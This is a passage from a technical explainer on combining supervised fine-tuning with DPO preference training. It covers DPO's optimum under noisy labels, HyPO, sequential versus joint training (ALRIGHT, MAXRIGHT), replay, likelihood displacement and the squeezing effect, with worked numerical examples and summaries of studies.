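Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, which means

$$\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The same expression appears in a more general result by Azar and colleagues, which Djuhera and colleagues describe. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO is equivalent to maximising the average of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model, where $q$ is the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to an alternative.

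The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_\theta(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose that after SFT, the model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, so the odds of B are 1 to 9. If 75% of raters prefer B, their odds are 3 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the two odds to get 1 to 3, so the model ends up giving B only 25% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. More training wouldn't change this, because the loss is already at its minimum.

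With $\beta = 1$, the calculation is Bayes' rule, with the SFT model as the prior and the raters' votes as the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ gives the votes more influence. At 0.5, the raters' odds are squared to 9 to 1, which cancels the SFT odds, and the model gives B 50% of the time. At 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, and the model gives B more than 99.9% of the time.

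For B to reach 50%, 90% of raters must prefer it when $\beta = 1$, which matches the SFT model's share for A, but only about 55.5% must prefer it when $\beta = 0.1$. At typical settings, then, a fairly slight preference among raters is enough to overturn a strong tendency from SFT, provided that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

In practice, training rarely reaches the minimum given by the formula. Most preference datasets have a single label for each pair, so for that pair $p$ is 1 and the formula has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as B approaches 100%. The length of training and the size of its steps limit the change. Yuan and colleagues made one pass through the data with a $\beta$ of 0.01. At that value the formula implies an almost complete switch to whatever the majority prefers, but the model still ranked 44.1% of the held-out pairs against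 their labels. This is partly because the model had not trained on those pairs and partly because one pass is far too short to reach the minimum.

For the same two answers, HyPO sets the reference margin to zero in the records where B is chosen, because that margin is negative, and keeps the positive margin in the records where A is chosen. With $\beta = 1$ and 75% of raters preferring B, the loss is lowest when the model gives B about 68% of the time, much closer to the raters' share than DPO's 25%. The problem with noisy labels appears when the raters are evenly split, perhaps because they are clicking at random. DPO then leaves B at 10%, while HyPO raises it to 25%, even though the labels show no preference for B.

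### Why a pessimistic pair need not be a conflict

The base model had more pessimistic pairs than the SimPO model, although nobody had yet fine-tuned it on any example answers. Its pessimistic pairs therefore can't reflect a conflict with SFT labels, so a figure of 45% or more doesn't mean that SFT and preference labels contradict each other almost half the time. Since the share of pessimistic pairs fell in the stronger models, SFT on UltraChat seems, if anything, to have brought the model slightly closer to the UltraFeedback labels overall.

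Length probably explains much of this, since longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities. Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.4, and the rejected one has 200 tokens with an average of −0.5. The totals are −120 and −100, so the margin is −20 and the pair is pessimistic, even though the chosen response is more predictable per token. UltraFeedback may contain many pairs like this, because language models used as judges often favour longer answers, as GPT-4-Turbo did in MultiPref.

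Yuan and colleagues counted pessimistic pairs without correcting for length, but SimPO trains on the average log-probability per token. SimPO could therefore have trained the model to give the chosen response a higher average than the rejected one but a lower total, which may explain some of the 45%.

A pair can also be pessimistic because of its wording, even when the model agrees with the chosen response about the facts. A model that nearly always tells people they can freeze cooked rice for a month may spread that answer over hundreds of phrasings, each with a tiny probability. The chosen response may have an unusual phrasing while the rejected one has a familiar phrasing. UltraFeedback drew its answers from 17 language models, so many of those answers are in a style that Llama is unlikely to produce.

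The count can also miss conflicts between the rules behind the two datasets. Suppose the SFT data taught a model to be brief and the raters liked warmth, but in one pair the warm answer was short and the cold one long. The reference margin could easily be positive, in which case the pair wouldn't count as pessimistic.

Yuan and colleagues say the agreement rate directly mirrors the decision a model makes in use. Like other margin-based measures, though, it only roughly indicates what the model will write, and it is most informative when there are few possible answers, such as yes and no.

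A better test for conflict would subtract the base model's margin from the SFT model's. Both models score the same two texts, so most of the effect of length and wording cancels out. If SFT lowered the margin, it moved the model away from the preference label, whether or not the pair ended up pessimistic. Bhandari and colleagues' relative accuracy uses the same kind of subtraction to compare two stages of preference training. Results would still need to be checked by hand, because SFT can lower the margin on a pair by making the model favour shorter answers in general.

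### Checking the labels against a reward model

The audit by Djuhera and colleagues gives a second estimate for UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets in which their reward model, FsfairX, disagreed with 20–30% of the labels. Another reward model gave broadly similar results.

In Yuan and colleagues' study, the model's likelihoods contradicted at least 45% of the labels. This figure needn't match the reward model's, because a likelihood measures how probable a text is, not how good it is. If both groups used much the same pairs, at least 15% of all pairs were pessimistic but had a label that matched the reward model's ranking. This minimum assumes that every label the reward model ranked against belonged to a pessimistic pair. Where a pessimistic pair's label matches the reward model's ranking, the label is probably fine, and the low likelihood of the chosen response probably comes from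 its length, its wording or a pattern the model has learned.

Some of the labels that contradict the reward model's ranking are close to arbitrary. UltraFeedback sometimes gives the chosen and rejected responses the same GPT-4 score, so the scores provide no basis for the label. In HelpSteer, the difference between the two rewards is usually near zero. The dataset of programming pairs had fewer such contradictions, perhaps because its makers deliberately put bugs into the rejected programs, making the better program easier to recognise.

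When two responses are nearly tied and only one judgement is recorded, the label is arbitrary, but DPO treats it as a unanimous preference. If many raters had judged the pair, $p$ would be close to a half and DPO would leave the model roughly where SFT had put it. If the single label contradicts the SFT model's ranking, DPO trains away a behaviour that at most a slim majority of raters would have objected to, and HyPO does so with a larger weight.

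A developer could combine HyPO with the reward-model filter from UltraMix, removing doubtful labels before HyPO increases the weight on the remaining pessimistic pairs. But this wouldn't resolve conflicts between labelling rules. If SFT taught a model to give short answers and both the raters and the reward model favour long ones, the filter would keep those pairs, and HyPO would push the model away from short answers faster than DPO would.

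## Why can training on one dataset after the other undo the first, and does training on both at once avoid it?

SFT and DPO change the same parameters, but the DPO loss contains no term for the SFT examples. If an update that fits a preference pair also makes an SFT answer less likely, the loss doesn't correct for this. In a paper first posted in October 2024, Fernando and colleagues prove that training in two stages can leave a model permanently short of the best available compromise between the two datasets. They propose training on both at once instead.

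### A model with one adjustable number

The proof represents a language model by the softmax formula

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top \phi_{y,x}}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta^\top \phi_{y',x}}}.$$

The feature vector $\phi_{y,x}$ is a fixed list of numbers describing answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The answer's score is $\theta^\top \phi_{y,x}$, a weighted sum of those numbers, and training changes only the weights $\theta$. This description is exact for a language model if developers train only its output layer, and is a simplification otherwise.

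The mixed loss puts a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on DPO and the rest on SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta).$$

According to the theorem, there are datasets for which DPO followed by SFT leaves this loss, in expectation, above its lowest possible value by more than a positive constant, however long the two stages run. For these datasets, this holds at every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1.

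The proof uses only one preference pair and one SFT example. They have different prompts with two possible answers each, and $\theta$ is a single number. In the rice example, $\theta$ would control how brief the model is. The preference pair favours a long, warm answer about freezing rice, and the SFT example teaches a brief answer about how long eggs keep. The log-odds of the warm rice answer are $-\theta/2$, and those of the brief egg answer are $\theta/2$, so DPO lowers $\theta$ and SFT raises it.

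With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixed loss in the proof is lowest at $\theta = -5$, where the model gives the warm rice answer 92% of the time and the brief egg answer 8%. The warm answer is still this likely at the minimum because the reference model already strongly favours it, and the DPO loss measures change from the reference model. After DPO and then SFT, $\theta$ ends at 0 or above. The warm answer is then no more likely than the brief one, and the mixed loss is at least 0.26 above its minimum. Longer SFT training moves $\theta$ even further from $-5$, because the SFT loss keeps falling as $\theta$ rises.

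This shows that some pairs of datasets behave this way, but gives no reason to think that a typical pair does. It covers DPO followed by SFT, which happens when someone fine-tunes a model that has already had preference training. Developers normally run SFT first, and the one-parameter model fails in that order too, because $\theta$ falls without limit if DPO keeps training on its single preference pair. But real DPO runs are short, so this is only weak evidence about them.

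### What the reference model leaves unprotected

DPO compares the model with the reference only on the answers in the preference dataset. In the softmax model, training on a pair moves $\theta$ in the direction $\phi_{y_w,x} - \phi_{y_l,x}$. This also changes the odds on other prompts whose answers differ in some of the same features.

Suppose that after SFT the model gives the brief egg answer 90% of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1. DPO then raises the margin on the rice pair by 3. Because the model has only one parameter, the log-odds of the brief egg answer fall by the same 3. This divides the odds by about 20, so the model now gives that answer 31% of the time.

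The loss does not depend on the egg answer, so a larger $\beta$ would protect that answer only by making the model learn less from the rice pair. To keep the egg answer while the rice answer changes, the loss must include a term computed on the egg prompt or similar prompts, and the model must have enough parameters to treat the two prompts differently.

### When one model could satisfy both datasets

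Joint training can recover both behaviours only if some setting of the parameters satisfies both datasets. Datasets are compatible for a given model if such a setting exists and contradictory if none does. The rice and egg examples concern different prompts, so their labels don't conflict, but they are still contradictory for the one-parameter model. They would probably be compatible for any model of practical size.

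Training on one dataset after the other can undo the first stage even when the datasets are compatible. Suppose that raising the log-odds of an SFT target by 1 lowers the margin on some preference pair by 0.6, and that raising the margin by 1 lowers the target's log-odds by 0.6. (In a real model, one would estimate this figure by comparing the gradients of the two losses.) Both quantities start at 0. SFT raises the target's log-odds to 3, which gives it a probability of 95%, and the margin falls to −1.8. DPO then raises the margin by 4.8 to reach 3, which lowers the target's log-odds by 2.88 to 0.12 and its probability to 53%.

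A model with both quantities at 3 exists, and small alternating updates would reach it. Each kind of update would have to contribute 7.5 in total, because the other kind would cancel 4.5 of it. Repeating the two full stages would also work, bringing the target's share to 88% after the second round and 93% after the third. The two behaviours are compatible, and the forgetting here comes from stopping after one round.

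*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) studies a similar problem, in which a linear model fits regression tasks exactly, one after another, without returning to earlier data. The paper defines forgetting as catastrophic when, for the worst possible collection of tasks, the loss on earlier tasks doesn't approach zero however long the sequence runs. It proves that the loss does approach zero for some orderings of the tasks.

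Two later papers assume that one model can solve every task perfectly. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) explains that this assumption excludes tasks that contradict each other, where forgetting the old task would be beneficial, but notes that performance on past tasks can still degrade significantly. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) bounds the loss after any number of steps by the distance between the current model and the joint solution. These results show that forgetting doesn't require a contradiction, but they concern squared error in linear models, so they don't predict how much a language model will forget after DPO.

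Fernando and colleagues illustrate the compatible case with a figure of a two-parameter model. Some parameter settings nearly minimise both losses, but sequential training moves past them, while the paper's joint methods reach them. The feature values listed in the appendix don't seem to fit the figure. With those values, an SFT step also raises the preference margin, so SFT shouldn't undo DPO. The list may contain a misprint. The regression results support the same point without relying on the figure.

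### When no model can

Now suppose that one prompt occurs in both datasets and has only two possible answers, A and B. A is the SFT target, and the preference label puts B above A. Let the reference model give each answer half the time, and let $\beta = 1$. If the trained model gives B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $-\log b$ and the SFT loss is $-\log(1-b)$, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = -\lambda \log b - (1-\lambda)\log(1-b).$$

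This is lowest when $b = \lambda$, so a model trained jointly gives both answers, in proportions that the developer sets. Sequential training would instead keep moving the model towards whichever answer the last stage favours.

Mixing the two answers may be worse than giving either one consistently. Giving half the people who ask about rice a brief reply and the other half a warm one does little harm. But if A contains refusals to explain how to pick a lock and B contains explanations, a model that refuses at random follows neither labelling rule. Developers then have to decide which rule should apply, or when each should.

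The weight $\lambda$ is also harder to interpret at ordinary settings. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO gradient is much smaller, so B's share is only about 6% at equal weights, and an even split requires $\lambda \approx 0.91$. B's share also depends on the reference model. With equal weights and $\beta = 1$, it would be 25% if the reference were an SFT model that gave A 90% of the time.

### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

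The obvious way to train on both datasets at once is to compute the mixed loss at every step, which Fernando and colleagues call Mix. This takes a lot of memory because the software has to keep the intermediate calculations for both losses.

Their first alternative, ALRIGHT, uses the DPO loss with probability $\lambda$ at each step and the SFT loss otherwise, so on average its updates follow the gradient of the mixed loss. In the softmax model both losses are convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The paper proves that the expected gap after $T$ steps is at most a constant multiple of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. On the rice and egg examples, ALRIGHT would therefore settle near the compromise at $\theta = -5$.

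MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss is further from its lowest value, after weighting. The developer first runs SFT and DPO separately to estimate the lowest loss each can reach. During training, MAXRIGHT computes both losses on a small batch and subtracts these estimates. It then multiplies the DPO excess by $\lambda$ and the SFT excess by $1-\lambda$, and updates the model on the loss with the larger result.

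Computing both losses at every step would be slow, so the version used in the main experiments computed both only every 10 steps and, in between, reused the last known value for the loss it wasn't training on. When the researchers lengthened the interval to 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the two objectives. MAXRIGHT has no convergence theorem.

According to the paper, the advantage of both algorithms is that they find a good compromise between the two losses. Neither changes the data, so inconsistent labels remain uncorrected.

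### The Llama experiment

For SFT, the researchers used 24,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. For DPO, they used 6,000 pairs from a version of HH-RLHF. They trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. For sequential training, they divided four passes through the data between SFT and DPO, and for the joint methods, they used corresponding values of $\lambda$.

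| Method | Win rate, $\lambda$ = 0.25 | Win rate, 0.5 | Win rate, 0.75 | MMLU, 0.25 | MMLU, 0.5 | MMLU, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential (SFT + DPO passes: 3+1, 2+2, 1+3) | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Mix | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

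For the win rate, GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers to HH-RLHF test prompts with the dataset's own chosen responses. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The theorem concerns DPO followed by SFT, but the appendix shows that the sequential Llama runs in the table used the usual order, with SFT first, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The win rates seem to be the opposite of what forgetting SFT would produce. The sequential model had its preference training last, so one might expect it to lose its SFT behaviour and do well on the preference dataset's prompts. The results may differ because the judge favoured the style of the SFT data. Alpaca-GPT4 contains GPT-4's own answers, and a related model did the judging.

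Sample answers fit this interpretation. When asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model replied, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The model trained with ALRIGHT gave a tidy paragraph listing equipment for different kinds of fishing. The sequential model seems to have lost GPT-4's thorough style and picked up the casual tone of HH-RLHF. If so, the win rate partly measured how well each model kept its SFT behaviour, and joint training's large advantage would be evidence that it reduces forgetting. A judge with different preferences might report a smaller difference.

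The MMLU scores are weak evidence either way. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT score between 0.8 points below and 2.8 points above the corresponding sequential model, and each scores below it in one of the three settings. The paper's statement that both methods consistently beat the baselines on MMLU doesn't match its table.

Fernando and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a smaller model, Pythia-1B, which they trained with SFT and DPO in both orders. The later stage had the greater influence each time. When DPO came first, sequential training ended up favouring the SFT loss, even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. When SFT came first, it reached a lower DPO loss than the joint methods but generally balanced the two losses less well.

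Joint training need not take much longer than sequential training. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added very little running time and sometimes took less, while Mix added up to 58% on Llama and up to 53% on Pythia. However, MAXRIGHT also needs the two preliminary runs that estimate the lowest losses. A developer can reuse those estimates for different values of $\lambda$.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of joint training. The researchers allowed joint training to stop once it reached a target based on the estimated best losses and a preliminary ALRIGHT run, but gave sequential training no stopping rule. Some of sequential training's disadvantage could therefore come from running DPO for too long. Stopping DPO when a held-out SFT loss began to rise would have made it a fairer baseline.

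The design also doesn't separate the effect of label conflict from that of distribution shift. Alpaca-GPT4 and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, sources of answers and tone, and no run changed the labels while keeping the texts fixed. Training on SFT examples throughout DPO would reduce forgetting whichever of these differences caused it.

Fernando and colleagues looked for inconsistent labels by matching each preference prompt with the most similar SFT prompt. Most pairs had similarity scores between about 0.57 and 0.78, which seemed to reflect sentence structure more than meaning. For some matched prompts, the chosen response had almost nothing in common with the SFT target. The researchers say this might indicate a conflict but call the evidence inconclusive. Prompts that share only their sentence structure should have different answers, so such mismatches would appear even if both datasets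 followed the same rule.

### Replay

Joint training is closely related to replay, the practice of mixing data from an earlier training stage into a later one. If a developer keeps SFT examples in the batches during DPO, training in effect minimises the mixed loss, and the amount of replay sets $\lambda$. The InstructGPT project used an early version of replay, mixing pretraining updates into its reinforcement learning to reduce drops in performance on standard benchmarks.

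Replay also works without the original data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model generate text before its next stage of training and used that text as the replay data. They either trained on it in the ordinary way or penalised any change in the model's next-token probabilities on it. The penalty is again the KL divergence, but measured on text that represents the earlier behaviour. It pulls the model towards its old behaviour on prompts outside the preference data, which the reference model in DPO doesn't do.

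In one test, a tiny model learned four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Without replay, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed, but replaying data it had generated itself eliminated the forgetting. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They generated the replay text by giving the model only the start-of-document marker and letting it continue. With the KL penalty on that text, the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell.

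The penalty worked just as well on text from another model's pretraining data, but ordinary training on that text increased forgetting. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forced the model to learn another distribution, while the penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. Replaying someone else's SFT data during DPO could do similar harm if its style differs from what the model originally learned.

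LoRA, by contrast, does not reliably prevent forgetting. In their test with mathematical text, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Replay can't make up for a model's lack of spare capacity. When Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter, it could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that loss. Datasets that are compatible for one model can therefore conflict for another that has little spare capacity. All these experiments used ordinary next-token training as the second stage, so the results may not carry over exactly to DPO.

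Too much replay gets in the way of new learning. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) finds that a large store of old examples makes replay resemble joint training, which reduces forgetting but weakens the signal from the new task. *Replay on Demand* (2026) tries to limit this cost in continued pretraining by using replay in response to measured forgetting. Its signal is the rise in loss on each replay example since the start of training:

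$$\rho(x;\theta_t) = \ell_{\theta_t}(x) - \ell_{\theta_0}(x).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $x$ and $\theta_0$ is the starting model. MAXRIGHT also uses the current losses to decide what to train on next. According to the paper, the signal detects only forgetting that raises the loss on the available replay data. For example, a developer who replays cooking questions might not notice a decline in polite refusals.

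The order of tasks may matter even with full replay. According to the theoretical analysis in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), learning tasks with stronger signals first helps the model learn those with weaker signals and can help prevent forgetting.

Another way to combine the objectives is ORPO, a training method that shares its name with the preference mixture mentioned earlier. It adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which removes the separate second stage. Fernando and colleagues point out that methods of this kind don't let developers use different datasets for SFT and preference training. Another approach trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters, but the original version has to hold three full sets of parameters.

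Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, used replay in the preference stage. They first taught models new facts through continued pretraining, then applied a modified DPO to help them retrieve those facts. To prevent forgetting, they added 43,835 general-purpose preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In an experiment on questions about long stories, a Llama model's average over six general benchmarks fell by 6.3 percentage points during continued pretraining but by only 0.8 during the preference stage. In another experiment, on facts that change over time, the average fell by 1.3 points during the preference stage.

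The paper attributes some of this stability to replay but includes no preference-stage run without it, so replay's contribution is unknown. The paper describes replay as half of the preference-stage data, but by the reported counts it was about 45% in the story experiment and only 10% in the other. Benchmark losses in the story experiment depended mainly on how far training had moved the model.

General replay also failed to protect the facts the models had just learned. When Yamamoto and Kawahara applied ordinary DPO to a Qwen model in the experiment on changing facts, the model's benchmark average rose by 0.9 points, but its accuracy on the facts fell from 84.4% to 48.5%. Most of the rejected responses were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style, so DPO made correct answers less likely. The replay pairs contained general conversation and did not train the model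 to keep those answers.

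## Can DPO cause forgetting when the labels do not conflict?

DPO can make a model lose a behaviour that both datasets reward, because the DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −11, and training lowers them to −12 and −18. The gap between them grows from 1 to 6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. But the chosen response is now about 7 times less likely than before, and the rejected one about 1,100 times less likely.

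The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so other answers must have gained what the chosen and rejected answers lost. That loss alone would hardly matter, because the pair started with only about 0.006% of the total. But each update changes parameters that affect every answer, so thousands of answers similar to the chosen one can become less likely too.

The DPO loss doesn't determine which answers gain probability. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) take a model that minimises the loss and, for a given prompt, scale down the probability of every response in the preference data by the same factor. They prove that the model still minimises the loss, no matter how the freed probability is divided among responses outside the data. A model could therefore fit the preference labels perfectly and still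 produce mostly nonsense.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) explain part of the imbalance between the two responses in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, then compare how steeply the loss changes with each ratio. The slope for the chosen response is $e^{-(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})}$ times as steep as the slope for the rejected one. In the example, where the margin has grown by 5, this factor is 0.7%, so the loss is far more sensitive to the rejected response.

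The imbalance disappears when measured in log-probabilities, where the two slopes are equal in size. The analysis also assumes that training can adjust the two probabilities separately, so it can explain why the chosen response's probability rises slowly but not why it falls. Explaining the fall requires knowing how an update aimed at one response affects others.

### Similar responses and likelihood displacement

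Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The researchers first ran SFT with the preferred token as the target, then ran DPO on a single prompt with the same token as the chosen response, so the labels could not conflict. The table gives the largest fall during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

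| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the table is harmless because the model still outputs "yes", only with a different spelling. Some of the other rows show real reversals, even though SFT and DPO rewarded the same word.

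A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and has another such list for every token. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. Suppose each list has two entries, for how negative and how emphatic a word is, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If the label prefers "No" to "Never", the difference is (−0.5, −1). Adding it to the hidden vector changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the label requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

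This sketch omits the changes that training makes to the tokens' own lists, which favour the chosen token. Razin and colleagues include these changes in their full analysis and find that the chosen response's probability falls more when the two responses are similar.

For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $S_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors along the chosen response and $S_l$ the sum along the rejected one, then

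$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2.$$

The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, except in the lowest-scoring group, where it rose. Earlier work had suggested that the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was a warning sign, but it barely predicted these changes.

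Response length strongly affects the score because hidden vectors in current models mostly point in similar directions. If they all had norm 1 and the same direction, a pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 300-token rejected one would score 20,000, and swapping the lengths would change the score to −60,000. A preference dataset that favours short answers could therefore be especially prone to displacement, even if the SFT data also favours them.

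### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two instruction-trained models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and had another model judge whether each was a refusal. They marked refusals as better than other responses, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were refusals or neither was. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The fall on test prompts was similar.

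For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal and, because the two were similar, lowered the probability of the other too. Some of that probability shifted to answers that complied.

When the researchers trained only on pairs with two refusals, the refusal rate still fell. Since every chosen response was a refusal, this is strong evidence of forgetting without a conflict over whether to refuse. The rate also fell when they trained only on pairs with two non-refusals, but that result is harder to interpret because the chosen responses complied with the requests, so the model could have learned to comply from the labels.

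Refusal rates rose instead of falling when DPO used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these pairs set a refusal against a compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an SFT loss on the full dataset also prevented the decline, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

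Razin and colleagues point out that displacement may often be benign in ordinary chat training, since DPO has improved many models on general instructions. Safety training is more at risk because a slight change in wording can turn a refusal into compliance, and because a model that already refuses produces many preference pairs in which both responses are refusals.

### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of an answer can also strengthen whatever the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They derive it from a formula for how one training step on an example $x_u$ changes the predictions on another input $x_o$:

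$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the model's predicted probabilities minus the label, so it gives the direction and strength of the update. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two inputs are for this model, using the gradients of its scores. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, so a token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the average.

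DPO has one such term for the chosen response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one. Both contain the DPO weight:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\big[\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u^{w})\,\mathcal{G}^{w} - \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u^{l})\,\mathcal{G}^{l}\big].$$

In this formula, $x_u^{w}$ and $x_u^{l}$ stand for the prompt together with the chosen or the rejected response.

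In a model with fixed hidden vectors, a training step on the rejected term alone, for one token, lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The table shows the result for four possible tokens and a step size of 1.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| After pushing down D | 80% | 14% | 6% | 0.2% |
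| After pushing down A | 60% | 28% | 11% | 1.2% |

Lowering the probability of the unlikely token D also lowers the probabilities of B and C, and all the lost probability goes to A, the most likely token. Lowering A instead spreads its probability over the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. The squeezing effect is stronger when the model is already confident and the rejected token is already unlikely.

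SFT's push towards a target token fades as the token becomes likely. DPO also pushes against the tokens of the rejected response, and that push doesn't fade as they become rare, so only the weight limits it. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, the weight often doesn't limit it enough when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that the model already gives a low probability.

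The effect should be strongest with off-policy data, where people or other models wrote both responses and the model being trained assigns both a low probability. Samples from the model itself tend to have higher probability, so training against them causes less squeezing.

Ren and Sutherland tested the account on 5,000 examples each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used the chosen responses as SFT targets, so the labels in the two stages agreed. For each prompt, they also tracked the log-probabilities of about a dozen other kinds of text, including paraphrases of both responses, answers to other questions and scrambled words. During DPO, the log-probability of the chosen response eventually fell, as did those of nearly all the other texts they tracked.

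To find the missing probability, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The chosen response's own log-probability had risen more slowly during SFT, from −130 to −90. The model had become much more confident in whatever it already preferred, which might explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. The measure doesn't show whether these tokens form a good answer.

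Squeezing and displacement by similarity can occur separately. If the text before a token is the same in both responses, the parts of the two DPO terms that cause squeezing cancel. One-token answers always meet this condition, so squeezing can't explain why "No" lost probability to "Yes". Squeezing should also be weak in the refusal experiment, since the model had written both responses. Sampling responses from the trained model therefore protects against squeezing but may worsen displacement by similarity, because a model's own samples are often alike.

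### The curvature explanation

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trace squeezing to the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. They follow the residual, the gap between the model's probabilities and the label. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the residual by approximately

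$$1 - \eta\mu\lambda,$$

where $\mu$ is the squared length of the hidden vector. For the chosen response, $\eta$ is positive and the residual shrinks. For the rejected one, $\eta$ is in effect negative, so the residual grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is greatest. With $|\eta|\mu = 0.1$ and constant curvature, 20 steps would multiply the residual by 2.7 at $\lambda = 0.5$ but by only 1.1 at $\lambda = 0.05$.

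Luo and colleagues illustrated this with a small three-class classifier. They trained it on class 0 for ten passes to imitate SFT, then trained it against class 1. Classes 1 and 2 both became less likely, and class 0 became more likely.

Class 0 was the SFT target, so in this case squeezing strengthened what SFT had taught. Whether squeezing causes forgetting in a language model depends on which answer is most likely after SFT. If it is the SFT target, DPO may strengthen that answer further while suppressing acceptable alternatives. If SFT made the target more likely but another answer still ranks first, DPO can instead strengthen an answer learned in pretraining.

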